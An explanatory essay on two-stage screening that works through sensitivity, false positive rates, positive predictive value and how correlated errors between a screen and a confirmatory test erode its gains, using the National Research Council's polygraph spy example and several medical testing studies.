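# Two-stage screening and correlated errors between deception tests

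## Why a second test is used, and what it gains when errors are independent

Two-stage screening is a way of searching a large group for something rare. Everyone takes a quick, cheap test (the screen), and only those who fail it take a second test (the confirmatory test), which usually costs more and makes fewer mistakes. In breast cancer screening, everyone gets a mammogram, and the few whose mammogram looks suspicious get a biopsy. In airport security, a machine X-rays every bag, and staff open the ones that look wrong. People who test for deception can use the same design. They may be testing an employee with a polygraph, the "lie detector" that records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure during questioning, or checking the honesty of an AI model.

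A confirmatory test can clear honest people whom the screen wrongly accused. It clears fewer of them when the two tests tend to err on the same people, that is, when their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the gain from the second test can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and the result is a baseline for measuring how much correlated errors reduce that gain.

### One test and a rare target

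The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the scientific evidence on polygraphs and their use in screening staff at US weapons laboratories. It gives the example of 10,000 hypothetical laboratory employees, 10 of whom are spies. All 10,000 take a polygraph test and deny spying. The base rate, the share of tested cases that are deceptive, is therefore 0.1 per cent.

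The imagined polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90. Each polygraph chart yields a score, and a person fails if their score is above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more liars but also accuses more honest people. The accuracy index is the area under the curve that plots the share of liars caught against the share of honest people accused, for every possible cut-off. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect test. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest person. An index of 0.90 is a generous assumption, because the National Research Council considers it better than anyone can expect of real polygraph testing.

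With the cut-off set to catch most of the spies, 8 of the 10 fail the test, and so do 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. Four quantities describe this result:

- Sensitivity is the share of deceptive cases that the test flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the test flags, here 1,598 out of 9,990, or 16 per cent. (Medical papers often give its complement, the specificity, here 84 per cent.)
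- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are in fact deceptive, here 8 out of 1,606, or 0.5 per cent.
- The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 80 over 16, or 5. A spy is five times as likely to fail this test as a loyal employee is.

The test catches four spies in five, but its PPV is only about 0.5 per cent, which means that about 199 of every 200 people it flags are loyal. This happens even when the test works as expected, because loyal people so outnumber spies that 16 per cent of them is far more people than 80 per cent of the spies.

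The Council's other imagined population, 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, shows how much of this comes from the base rate. The same polygraph with the same cut-off flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, which gives a PPV of 83 per cent. Only the base rate has changed, since the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the likelihood ratio are the same as before.

If we express the base rate as odds, the ratio of deceptive cases to honest ones, a positive result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 5 here. Among the suspects, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 5 to 1. Among the employees, they start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 200.

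One remedy is a stricter cut-off. The National Research Council calculates results for the laboratory employees at three settings of the same test. The last three columns are calculated from its counts.

| Cut-off | Spies flagged (of 10) | Loyal employees flagged (of 9,990) | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8 | 1,598 | 16% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 3.4% | 15 | 1.4% |
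| Strict | 2 | 39 | 0.4% | 51 | 4.9% |

The strict setting flags only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies 99.5 per cent of all employees correctly, but that figure means little when spies are so rare, because declaring everyone loyal without any test would be correct for 99.9 per cent. With a single test of given accuracy, moving the cut-off can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

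These figures are rough, and only their orders of magnitude matter. They assume that the scores of liars and of honest people follow two bell curves of equal width. The National Research Council chose this assumption for convenience and warned against taking the results literally. Another of its tables, based on the same model, gives 208 false accusations per spy at the loose setting instead of 200, apparently because the example rounds the false positive rate down to 16 per cent.

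### Two ways to combine two tests

A second test adds information, which moving the screen's cut-off does not. There are two simple rules for combining its result with the screen's.

In series testing, only people flagged by the screen take the confirmatory test, and they count as positive only if it flags them too. In parallel testing, as the National Research Council uses the term, one positive result is enough. For example, a security office would be testing in parallel if it gave everyone a polygraph, a background check and a psychological test, and cleared only those who passed all three.

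Other papers use these terms differently. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses "parallel" only for the schedule, in which everyone takes every test, whatever rule then combines the results. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) separates the rule from the schedule, which is the clearest approach. For example, an office could give both tests to all 10,000 employees on the same day and still require two positives to flag someone. It would flag the same people as series testing but pay for many unnecessary tests.

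Böttcher and his co-authors also show why these two rules get so much attention. Two yes-or-no tests allow sixteen rules for turning a pair of results into a verdict. If both tests are better than guessing, the only rules worth considering are "both positive", "either positive" and relying on one test alone. Every other rule has lower sensitivity or more false positives, with no improvement in the other measure.

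The accuracy of series testing follows from multiplying fractions. Take the honest cases alone. The screen flags some fraction of them. The confirmatory test then flags some fraction of those, which we can call the second-stage false positive rate. The share of honest people who fail both tests is therefore

combined false positive rate = screen's false positive rate × second-stage false positive rate.

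This holds for any two tests. The difficulty is that the second-stage rate describes a peculiar group, namely honest people who have already failed one deception test, and the published false positive rate of the confirmatory test usually describes honest people in general. Substituting the published rate for the second-stage rate requires an assumption called conditional independence: among honest cases, the result of one test says nothing about the result of the other, and the same is true among deceptive cases. Given that assumption,

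combined false positive rate = false positive rate of the screen × false positive rate of the confirmatory test,

combined sensitivity = sensitivity of the screen × sensitivity of the confirmatory test.

Conditional independence assumes that the two tests have nothing in common except that both respond to deception. Because of that shared response, two good tests should agree more often than chance across all 10,000 employees. Two tests that both respond to nervousness, for example, would violate the assumption.

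In parallel testing, a person is cleared only by passing both tests, so if the tests are independent, the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose all 10,000 employees take the polygraph at its loose setting and an independent test that is equally accurate. A spy's chance of escape falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so the two tests together catch 9.6 of the 10 spies on average. But an honest employee's chance of being cleared is only 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71 per cent, so about 2,940 loyal employees are accused. The PPV drops to 0.3 per cent, lower than with one test. Parallel testing is useful for ruling people out as spies, since someone who passes both tests is very probably innocent, but it worsens the problem of false accusations when almost everyone tested is honest.

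Dividing the combined sensitivity by the combined false positive rate gives the series rule in its most convenient form. The likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after two positive results = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the screen × likelihood ratio of the confirmatory test.

The screen turns the original odds into new odds, which become the starting point for the next test. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* describes this step as using the previous posterior probability as the current prior. The formula extends to any number of tests, provided they are all conditionally independent. *A modular approach to integrating multiple data sources into real-time clinical prediction*, which estimates whether a child's diarrhoea has a viral cause, derives the same product for several sources of evidence and identifies the step that requires this assumption.

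### Retesting the 1,606

The Council's table covers one test. What follows extends it by arithmetic, with second tests invented for the purpose and independence taken for granted.

Suppose the second test is no better than the polygraph, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 16 per cent, and all 1,606 flagged employees take it. On average, it flags 6.4 of the 8 spies and 256 of the 1,598 loyal employees. It clears more than 1,300 people who would otherwise have stayed on the list. The PPV rises from 0.5 to 2.4 per cent, which matches the odds formula, since odds of 1 to 999 multiplied by 5 twice are about 1 to 40.

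That is better than anything the polygraph can do alone. At its middle cut-off, the polygraph flags 5 spies and 340 loyal employees, while the two-test sequence catches more spies and flags fewer loyal employees. Still, the sequence leaves 40 loyal people under suspicion for every spy, and few managers would act on a list like that.

The gain is larger if the second test is much better than a polygraph-like test. A detailed investigation that flags 90 per cent of spies and only 1 per cent of loyal employees has a likelihood ratio of 90. Of the 1,606 people flagged by the first screen, it would flag, on average, 7.2 spies and 16 loyal employees. The PPV rises to 31 per cent, so almost one in three people on the final list is a spy, even though the base rate was one in a thousand and the first screen was mediocre.

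Nearly all of the difference between 2.4 and 31 per cent comes from the false positive rate. Raising only the second test's sensitivity, from 80 to 90 per cent, while leaving its false positive rate at 16 per cent increases the PPV to just 2.7 per cent. Leaving the sensitivity at 80 per cent and cutting the false positive rate to 1 per cent increases it to 29 per cent. The purpose of the confirmatory test is to clear honest people, so a low false positive rate matters most. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, so the investigation in this example is an ideal rather than a description of practice.

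*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pattern with more realistic inputs. It simulated Covid-19 screening with a rapid antigen test, followed by a laboratory PCR test for those who were positive. The rapid test was assumed to have a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 3 per cent, and the PCR test 90 and 2 per cent. In a population of 100,000 with 50 infections, the rapid test flagged 35 infected people and 2,999 healthy ones. After the PCR test, 32 infected and 60 healthy people were left, raising the PPV from about 1 per cent to about a third. This simulation also assumed that the two tests' errors were independent, which the paper lists as a limitation.

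### The price in missed cases

Series testing never finds a deceptive case that the screen missed, and each further stage loses some of the cases already caught, because no test has perfect sensitivity. The polygraph let 2 spies through. If the second test is the investigation, it lets another 0.8 through on average. If it is the polygraph-like test, it lets another 1.6 through. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that a screen with poor sensitivity damages the whole sequence, however sensitive the next test is, because the people it wrongly clears never take that test. In the National Research Council's airport example, opening a suspicious bag corrects a false alarm, but no one opens a bag containing a weapon that looked harmless on the X-ray.

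The losses are easy to overlook when the target is rare, because the numbers are small. They are much easier to see in the other population that Pokharel and colleagues simulated, a hospital setting where 20,000 of 100,000 people have the infection. Confirming the positives cuts false alarms from 2,400 to 48, but raises the number of infected people missed from 6,000 to 7,400. The PCR test alone would have missed 2,000.

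Repeating a mediocre test many times shows how the two effects oppose each other. Here is the employee example again with up to five independent tests, each as accurate as the loose polygraph and given only to people who failed all the earlier ones.

| Number of tests | Spies still flagged | Loyal employees still flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
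| 3 | 5.1 | 41 | 11% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 76% |

A flagged employee is more likely than not to be a spy only after five tests, and by then the tests have missed two-thirds of the spies. Three tests still do better than a single polygraph with a strict cut-off, catching 5 spies instead of 2 while leaving about as many loyal employees under suspicion (41 compared with 39). But five deception tests with unrelated errors would be very hard to find.

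The usual way to lose fewer true cases is to make the screen deliberately loose and use the confirmatory test to sort through the many people it flags. This is normal in medicine, where, as the National Research Council notes, the cut-off of a first test is usually low enough to include a high proportion of the people who have the disease. A looser screen also means more follow-up. When our imaginary investigation follows the polygraph, the loose setting leads to 1,606 investigations, which end with 7.2 spies and 16 loyal employees flagged. The middle setting leads to only 345 investigations and ends with 4.5 spies and 3.4 loyal employees flagged. The strict setting leads to 41, and ends with 1.8 spies and almost no loyal employees flagged. The PPV rises from 31 to 57 to 82 per cent as the setting gets stricter, so an agency that looked only at the PPV would choose the setting that misses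 the most spies. The right setting depends on how bad it is to miss a spy compared with carrying out an investigation and falsely accusing a loyal employee, which can't be calculated from these figures.

### Which test goes first

The cheaper test normally goes first because everyone has to take it. In the employee example, series testing requires 10,000 polygraphs and 1,606 investigations, while giving both tests to everyone would require 10,000 of each. Suppose a polygraph costs one unit and an investigation costs fifty. The programme costs about 90,000 units if the polygraph goes first. It costs about 500,000 if the investigation goes first, because all 10,000 employees are investigated and only the 109 flagged by the investigation take the polygraph.

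The cheaper sequence starts with whichever test costs less per person cleared, because a test that clears more people leaves fewer for the next stage. The polygraph clears 8,394 of the 10,000 employees and the investigation would clear 9,891, so the polygraph should go first as long as it costs less than about 85 per cent of what an investigation costs. If the two cost the same, the investigation should go first. In practice, prices usually differ so much that starting with the cheaper test is a safe rule.

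A test can be slow or intrusive as well as expensive. In the low-infection simulation by Pokharel and colleagues, screening with the rapid test cuts the number of PCR tests from 100,000 to 3,034 and the average wait for a result from 24 hours to a little over one. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on diagnosing neglected tropical diseases, concludes that it is acceptable for a confirmatory test to be expensive or laborious because so few people need it.

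The order of the two tests does not affect who is finally flagged. Under the series rule, employees are flagged only if they fail both the polygraph and the investigation, and the same employees fail both whichever comes first. The National Research Council's product rule therefore gives the same combined sensitivity and false positive rate in either order, and Pokharel and colleagues also say that order makes no difference to either. This holds even when errors are correlated, because the correlation changes the number of people who fail both tests by the same amount in both orders. In an appendix on combining sources of information, however, the Council writes that each rearrangement of the tests gives "a new serial test with different properties". As a statement about accuracy, this is wrong, or at least needs qualifying.

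Both orders end with the same 7.2 spies and 16 loyal employees on the final list, but the intermediate stages differ. If the polygraph goes first, 1,606 people are suspects after the first stage, and only 0.5 per cent of them are spies. If the investigation goes first, there are 109 suspects after that stage, and about 8 per cent are spies. The Council's main text makes a similar point when it discusses where to place an additional test. An extra test before the polygraph would raise the base rate among the people who take the polygraph, while one after it would reduce the number of detailed investigations. If "properties" means cost, delay and the number of people who come under suspicion, the remark in the appendix is correct.

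The order of the tests can also alter the outcome, for example when the cut-offs change with it. Fanshawe and colleagues distinguish fixed thresholds from adaptive ones, which vary with a test's place in the sequence. An agency that uses a loose polygraph cut-off for screening and a strict one for confirmation is in effect using two different tests, so changing the polygraph's place in the sequence also changes which of the two is used.

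The other situation arises when taking one test affects the result of the next. A loyal employee who has just heard that she failed a polygraph may well be more anxious in the interview that follows. The first result can also influence the examiner. The National Research Council warns that examiners who see a colleague's verdict before they score a chart will tend to agree with it, which will probably make the final decision less accurate. An investigator who opens a file marked "deception indicated" is in much the same position, but would not be if the investigation had come before the polygraph.

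## What it means for two tests to share errors

Retesting the 1,606 flagged employees cleared most of the loyal ones because the calculation assumed that the two tests were conditionally independent. When two tests share errors, that assumption is false, and an honest person who fails one test is more likely than other honest people to fail the other. Agreement between the tests doesn't show that they share errors, because two good tests often agree anyway.

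### Agreeing on the truth and agreeing on mistakes

The National Research Council's imaginary criminal suspects show the difference more clearly than its spies do, because half of the 10,000 are guilty. Suppose all the suspects take the polygraph and a second test that is equally accurate and conditionally independent of it. The guilty suspects' results look like this:

| Guilty suspects | Second test flags | Second test clears | Total |
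|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph flags | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Polygraph clears | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

And these are the results of the innocent suspects:

| Innocent suspects | Second test flags | Second test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph flags | 128 | 672 | 800 |
| Polygraph clears | 672 | 3,528 | 4,200 |
| Total | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |

Because the tests are conditionally independent, the second one flags 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 16 per cent of innocent suspects, regardless of their polygraph results.

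When the two tables are added together, 69 per cent of the 4,800 suspects who fail the polygraph also fail the second test, compared with 28 per cent of those who pass the polygraph. The tests share no errors, but their results have a correlation of 0.41 across all suspects because guilty suspects are more likely to fail each test. To find shared errors, we have to know who is guilty and look at guilty and innocent suspects separately.

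The usual measure starts from the share of a group that fails both tests. Among honest people,

conditional covariance = share who fail both tests − (false positive rate of test 1 × false positive rate of test 2).

The same formula applies to deceptive people, with sensitivities in place of false positive rates. If the tests are conditionally independent, the covariance is zero in both groups.

If 200 innocent suspects fail both tests instead of 128, the covariance is 200/5,000 − 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.0144. Each test still flags 800 innocent suspects, so the number who fail only the first test drops from 672 to 600, as does the number who fail only the second. The number who pass both rises from 3,528 to 3,600. Every cell changes by 72, so a single number describes the dependence between two tests in each group. *Modeling conditional dependence among multiple diagnostic tests* (Wang, Dendukuri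 and colleagues, 2017) shows that longer sequences are harder to describe. Three tests need four numbers for each group, because knowing how often each pair of tests errs together does not determine how often all three do.

Dividing the covariance by a measure of how much each test's results vary turns it into a correlation, known as phi:

phi = covariance ÷ √[f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)],

where f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates (or, among deceptive people, the two sensitivities). For the innocent suspects, phi is 0.0144 ÷ 0.1344, or about 0.11. That sounds negligible, but it means that the second test flags 25 per cent of the innocent people sent to it instead of 16 per cent, and that the number of innocent people who fail both tests is more than half as large again.

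Among guilty suspects, a positive correlation helps in series testing. If the second test caught exactly the same people as the polygraph, all 4,000 would remain on the list after the second stage, instead of 3,200. A single correlation for the whole population would therefore mix a harmful effect with a helpful one.

### Why a small correlation can mean complete overlap

Phi can reach 1 only if the two tests flag the same number of people in the group. Confirmatory tests usually have a much lower false positive rate than the screen, so the highest possible value of phi is often far below 1.

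The detailed investigation in the employee example flags 1 per cent of honest people, so it would wrongly flag 50 of the 5,000 innocent suspects, while the polygraph wrongly flags 800. If the tests are independent, the polygraph also flags about 8 of those 50. In the worst case, the polygraph flags all 50. Even then, the other 750 people it wrongly flags pass the investigation, so phi is only 0.23, with a covariance of 0.01 − 0.0016 = 0.0084.

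The correlation between the two tests' errors can be at most 0.23 here. Many people would call that weak, but it raises the second-stage false positive rate from 1 per cent to 6.25 per cent (50 out of 800).

One solution is to divide the covariance by the largest value it could take, given the two false positive rates. The result is 0 for independent tests and 1 for complete overlap. Warrens (2008), in *On Association Coefficients for 2 × 2 Tables*, proved that dividing either phi or Cohen's kappa (another common measure of agreement) by its largest possible value gives the same coefficient, called Loevinger's H. Wang and colleagues call this ratio "relative dependence".

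Phi also has a lower limit, because the number of people who fail both tests cannot be negative. With rates of 16 and 1 per cent, the limit is about −0.04, at which no innocent person fails both tests and the second test clears all 800. A negative correlation would therefore be better than independence, although it would take luck to find two deception tests that reliably err on different people.

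The size of the covariance can also be misleading, because a small value can matter when few people have the condition being tested for. Wang and colleagues simulated three tuberculosis tests, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and set the covariance among healthy people to zero because its largest possible value, 0.0099, was "trivially small". An error of that size would matter little in their simulated population, where 40 per cent had the disease. But among 9,990 loyal employees in a workforce with only 10 spies, a covariance of 0.0099 instead of zero raises the number who fail two such tests from about 1 to about 100.

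### How a hidden trait makes errors coincide

A covariance measures how much the errors of two tests overlap, but not why. They may overlap because people differ in some way that affects both tests and that the testers don't record. For example, Wang and colleagues analysed data on 749 South African children in hospital with suspected tuberculosis, who had taken five tests. Four of the tests depend on how many bacteria a child carries, which was unknown, so several tests are likely to miss the same sick child if that child has few bacteria.

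*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) works out how much correlation a hidden trait can produce. In the simplest version, a person either has the trait or does not. Let q be the share of the group that has it. A test's shift is the difference between the rate at which it flags people with the trait and the rate at which it flags people without it. If the trait is the only thing that links the two tests within the group, then

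covariance = q × (1 − q) × shift of test 1 × shift of test 2.

Suppose a share q of the group has the trait, the tests flag people without it at rates a₁ and a₂, and having it shifts those rates by s₁ and s₂. The share of the group that fails both tests is q(a₁ + s₁)(a₂ + s₂) + (1 − q)a₁a₂. The tests' overall rates are a₁ + qs₁ and a₂ + qs₂. Subtracting the product of these rates from the share that fails both leaves q(1 − q)s₁s₂.

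A trait that affects only one test produces no covariance, however badly it distorts that test, because the shifts in the two tests are multiplied and one of them is zero. If the trait makes people more likely to fail one test and less likely to fail the other, the covariance is negative.

For an example, suppose that 2 per cent of innocent people fail every deception test they take. Perhaps any accusation makes them visibly distressed. The overall false positive rate is still 16 per cent, which means that everyone else must fail at a rate of one in seven, or about 14.3 per cent. This is what happens to the 5,000 innocent suspects:

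| Innocent suspects | Number | Fail the first test | Fail both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 4,900 | 700 | 100 |
| Total | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |

The share who fail both tests is 0.040, compared with 0.0256 if the tests were independent. The formula gives the same gap of 0.0144, calculated as 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.857 × 0.857. This small group is enough to raise the number of double failures to the 200 in the earlier example. Its members are 2 per cent of the innocent suspects but half of those still accused after the second test.

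A reader could not detect such a group from the published accuracy of either test, because each test has a false positive rate of 16 per cent with or without it. More tests of the same sort would not help these people. Five independent tests left one of 9,990 loyal employees under suspicion. If 2 per cent of those employees fail every test, five tests leave about 200 under suspicion.

A common trait with a mild effect adds far fewer shared errors. If half of all innocent people are slightly nervous, and each test flags 21 per cent of them and 11 per cent of the rest, the average is again 16 per cent, but the covariance is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0025. About 141 innocent suspects then fail both tests, 13 more than under independence, whereas the rare but extreme trait added 72.

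This fits the general result in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* that the largest possible covariance comes from a two-valued trait with a very strong effect on both tests. In the paper's simulations, ignoring the dependence usually caused little bias, even when the trait had a moderate effect. This is only limited reassurance for deception screening, because the bias is in statistical estimates made without knowing who is really ill. A covariance too small to bias those estimates much may still leave many innocent people accused when deception is rare.

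### Four causes of shared errors

The simplest cause is that both tests measure the same signal. *Two imperfect tests*, a chapter on estimating the accuracy of diagnostic tests, gives the example of two antibody tests, one using blood and the other milk. An infected animal that produces few antibodies may well test negative on both. Similarly, two examiners who score the same polygraph chart both have to interpret any oddities in it.

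Repeating a single test is the extreme case. Fanshawe and colleagues report on 1,299 patients without bowel cancer who twice took a test for traces of blood in the stool, a possible sign of the disease. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of them, and the second flagged 63 of those 129 again. Of the 1,170 patients who passed the first test, 48 failed the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have failed both tests, and phi would have been zero instead of 0.48. The test detects blood from any source, so a patient with a lasting cause of bleeding other than cancer could easily fail twice.

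Two tests that measure different things can also share errors because of a confounder, which is something other than deception that affects both measurements. Fear is the obvious candidate in lie detection, since anxiety about being tested affects the bodily responses that a polygraph records, according to the National Research Council. A shared confounder is harder to spot than a shared signal because two tests that look quite different may still respond to the same emotion.

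Errors can also spread from one test to the next when the second examiner knows the first result. Suppose the examiner copies the first verdict in a quarter of cases and judges the rest independently, with the usual false positive rate of 16 per cent. Of the 800 innocent suspects who failed the first test, the examiner flags 296 instead of 128. No trait of the suspects explains the 168 extra false positives, and hiding the first result would prevent them. This is harder in series testing, because examiners can guess that anyone sent to them has already failed. Mixing in some people who passed would make that guess unreliable.

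The last cause is a mistake in the reference labels, the records of who was really honest that researchers use to judge a test. These records are often doubtful in lie detection because, as the National Research Council points out, the truth is hard to establish in real investigations. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 people recorded as innocent are actually guilty, and that all 5,000 take two independent tests, each of which flags 90 per cent of guilty people and 1 per cent of innocent ones. About 41 people fail both. A researcher who trusts the records will count 41 shared false positives, where independence would predict about 2, and will calculate a phi of 0.42. Nearly all of the 41 are guilty, and both tests were right about them.

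The hidden trait in that example is guilt itself, and the correlation disappears once someone corrects the records. But the tests actually share errors if developers use the same faulty records to design both. If the records wrongly list a certain kind of honest person as deceptive, the tests may both flag people of that kind.

Label errors don't explain every correlation. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for cancers that the hospital records might have missed, their estimate of phi among patients without cancer changed only from 0.479 to 0.477.

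### Do different methods guarantee independent errors?

A natural way to avoid shared errors is to choose two tests that work differently. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* states that conditional independence is tenable only if the tests rest on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a PCR test for a pathogen's genetic material. This makes different biology a requirement for independence but does not guarantee it. *Two imperfect tests* warns that demonstrating independence is difficult, and often impossible, even for tests that use very different biological processes.

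The polygraph and the thermal camera are a good test case for the argument that lie detection tests using different methods make different errors. The polygraph needs sensors attached to the body, while the camera measures the temperature of the face from a distance. Pavlidis and Levine (2002), in *Thermal Facial Screening for Deception Detection*, proposed adding the camera to polygraph examinations as an extra source of information, and also suggested using it for mass screening. If the argument is right, the two instruments should work well together.

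The polygraph and thermal imaging of the face both respond to fear. Gołaszewski, Zajac and Widacki describe earlier experiments in which increased blood flow warmed the skin around the eyes immediately after the subject was startled. They add that this blood flow provides physiological data similar in type to the data from the polygraph's sensors. Tsiamyrtzis, Dowdall and colleagues (2005), in *Imaging Facial Physiology for the Detection of Deceit*, also cite work that links blood flow around the eyes to stress. An honest person who is terrified of being disbelieved may therefore show both the sweating that the polygraph records and the warming around the eyes that the thermal camera records.

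The hidden-trait formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 per cent of innocent suspects are badly frightened, and that each instrument flags 70 per cent of the frightened ones and 10 per cent of the others. Each instrument then has a false positive rate of 16 per cent. Of the 5,000 innocent suspects, 290 fail both tests, compared with 128 if the errors were independent. Replacing the camera with an equally accurate check of travel records, which fear would not affect, would reduce the number to 128.

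These percentages are invented, but they show why two tests can share errors even when they use different equipment. They share errors when the same things cause errors in both. The National Research Council saw some promise in measuring brain activity because well-chosen brain measures might get closer to the mental processes involved in deception than sweating or blood flow can. A test that came close enough would be less likely to react to fear. Two tests of the same kind can also have independent errors if those errors come from random noise, such as a loose sensor, which is unlikely to affect the same person twice.

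Researchers cannot determine from physiology alone how often the polygraph and the camera wrongly flag the same honest people. They would have to use both instruments on a large number of people known to be honest. Pollina and Ryan (2004), in *Relationship between facial skin surface temperature reactivity*, used both on 25 US Army trainees, but they told 12 of them to commit a mock crime, which left only 13 innocent. With a false positive rate of 16 per cent, each instrument would wrongly flag about two of the 13, far too few to tell whether the two tend to flag the same people.

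## How shared errors reduce the positive predictive value

In the employee example, following the polygraph with a detailed investigation raised the PPV from 0.5 per cent to 31 per cent. That result assumes that loyal employees who failed the polygraph are no more likely than other loyal employees to fail the investigation. If they are more likely to fail it, only one person in fifteen on the final list may be a spy, even though the published accuracy of both tests is unchanged.

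### Adding the covariance to the product rules

Under independence, the combined rates in series testing are simple products. When errors are correlated, each product needs one more term, which is the covariance for that group:

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ + covariance among honest cases,

combined sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ + covariance among deceptive cases,

where f₁ and f₂ are the false positive rates of the two tests and s₁ and s₂ are their sensitivities. Veterinary researchers use the same formulas. In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, they combine a blood test and a faecal test for an intestinal disease of sheep in this way.

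The PPV is the share of tested people who are deceptive and fail both tests, divided by the share of tested people who fail both tests. If p is the base rate, c_D the covariance among deceptive cases and c_H the covariance among honest ones, then

PPV = p(s₁s₂ + c_D) ÷ [p(s₁s₂ + c_D) + (1 − p)(f₁f₂ + c_H)].

The odds version is easier to use. Let the second-stage sensitivity be the share of deceptive cases flagged by the screen that the confirmatory test also flags. Then, for any two tests,

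odds after two positive results = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the screen × (second-stage sensitivity ÷ second-stage false positive rate).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the second test among people who have already failed the first. This ratio is 90 for the investigation if the two tests' errors are independent, and lower if loyal people who fail the first test are more likely than other loyal people to fail the second.

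A correlation of a given size does more damage when the tests rarely accuse honest people. Relative to independence, the number of honest people who fail both tests grows by a factor of

1 + phi × √[(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) ÷ (f₁f₂)],

where phi is the correlation among honest cases. The square root is about 5 for two polygraph-like tests that each flag 16 per cent of honest people. It is about 23 for the polygraph followed by the investigation, and 99 for two tests that each flag 1 per cent. A phi of 0.1 therefore multiplies the number of double failures by 1.5 in the first case, 3.3 in the second and 11 in the third.

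### When a second test helps at all

A second test raises the positive predictive value (PPV) only if, among people flagged by the screen, it flags a larger share of the deceptive ones than of the honest ones. If the shares are equal, fewer people remain flagged, but the proportion of them who are deceptive stays the same. If the test flags a larger share of the honest people, the PPV falls.

A test that works well on its own can fail to meet this condition. Suppose the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph take a second, equally accurate test, and the two tests err on the same loyal employees but independently on spies. The second test flags all 1,598 loyal employees again and clears, on average, 1.6 of the 8 spies, so the PPV drops from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent.

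Fanshawe and colleagues note that requiring two positives usually raises the PPV, but may not when the tests are highly correlated and the strength of the correlation differs between the two groups. If two polygraph-like tests err independently on spies, the second test stops raising the PPV once the correlation (phi) between their errors on loyal employees reaches about 0.76.

Real tests can fall well short of that level and still lose most of their value. In the repeated bowel cancer test, where phi was 0.48 among patients without cancer, the first test flagged 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 others, for a PPV of 6.5 per cent. The second flagged 8 of the 9 and 63 of the 129, raising the PPV to 11 per cent. Independent errors would have raised it to about 40 per cent. The second test has a likelihood ratio of about 9 across all patients but only 1.8 among those who had already tested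 positive. The figures for cancer patients are rough because there were only ten, but most of the shortfall comes from the much larger group without cancer.

### The 31 per cent example with shared errors

We assume that the polygraph and the investigation err independently on spies, so an average of 7.2 spies always remain on the final list. The table shows the effect of increasing the correlation between the two tests' errors on loyal employees.

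| Correlation (phi) among loyal employees | Second-stage false positive rate | Loyal employees on the final list | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 16 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 34 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 52 | 12% |
| 0.23 (complete overlap) | 6.25% | 100 | 6.7% |

Even with complete overlap, the investigation clears almost 94 per cent of the loyal employees sent to it. But the polygraph flags about 1,600 of them, so each additional percentage point in the second-stage false positive rate adds 16 loyal people to a list with only 7 spies on it.

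The agency could also skip the polygraph and investigate all 10,000 employees. It would flag 9 spies and 100 loyal people, a PPV of about 8 per cent. With complete overlap, the two-stage programme flags the same 100 loyal people and fewer spies. The polygraph no longer protects any loyal person whom the investigation would wrongly flag, and only saves money by reducing the number of investigations from 10,000 to 1,606.

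Shared errors also change how a loose screen compares with a strict one. When errors were independent, a stricter polygraph cut-off gave a higher PPV after the investigation but missed more spies. The next table repeats the comparison with correlated errors among loyal employees.

| Polygraph cut-off | PPV if errors are independent | PPV if phi is 0.1 | PPV with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
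| Loose | 31% | 12% | 6.7% |
| Middle | 57% | 17% | 4.3% |
| Strict | 82% | 21% | 4.4% |

The highest PPV is also the most sensitive to shared errors. At the strict cut-off, the polygraph flags 39 loyal employees, and an independent investigation would clear all but 0.4 of them on average. The PPV of 82 per cent depends on that low number. If all 39 also fail the investigation, the final list contains 39 loyal employees and 1.8 spies. The strict screen then has a lower PPV than the loose one, and it still misses four times as many spies at the first stage.

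### Why overlap among spies matters less

Correlated errors on deceptive people raise the positive predictive value because, as Pokharel and colleagues note, they make the second test more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first.

In the employee example, the investigation confirms 7.2 of the 8 spies flagged by the polygraph if the two tests' errors on spies are independent, and all 8 if they overlap completely. If errors on loyal employees are independent, confirming all 8 spies raises the PPV from 31 to 33 per cent. If errors overlap completely in both groups, the final list has 8 spies and 100 loyal employees, and the PPV is 7.4 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent if only the errors on loyal employees overlap. Overlap among spies therefore raises the PPV by far less than overlap among loyal employees lowers it.

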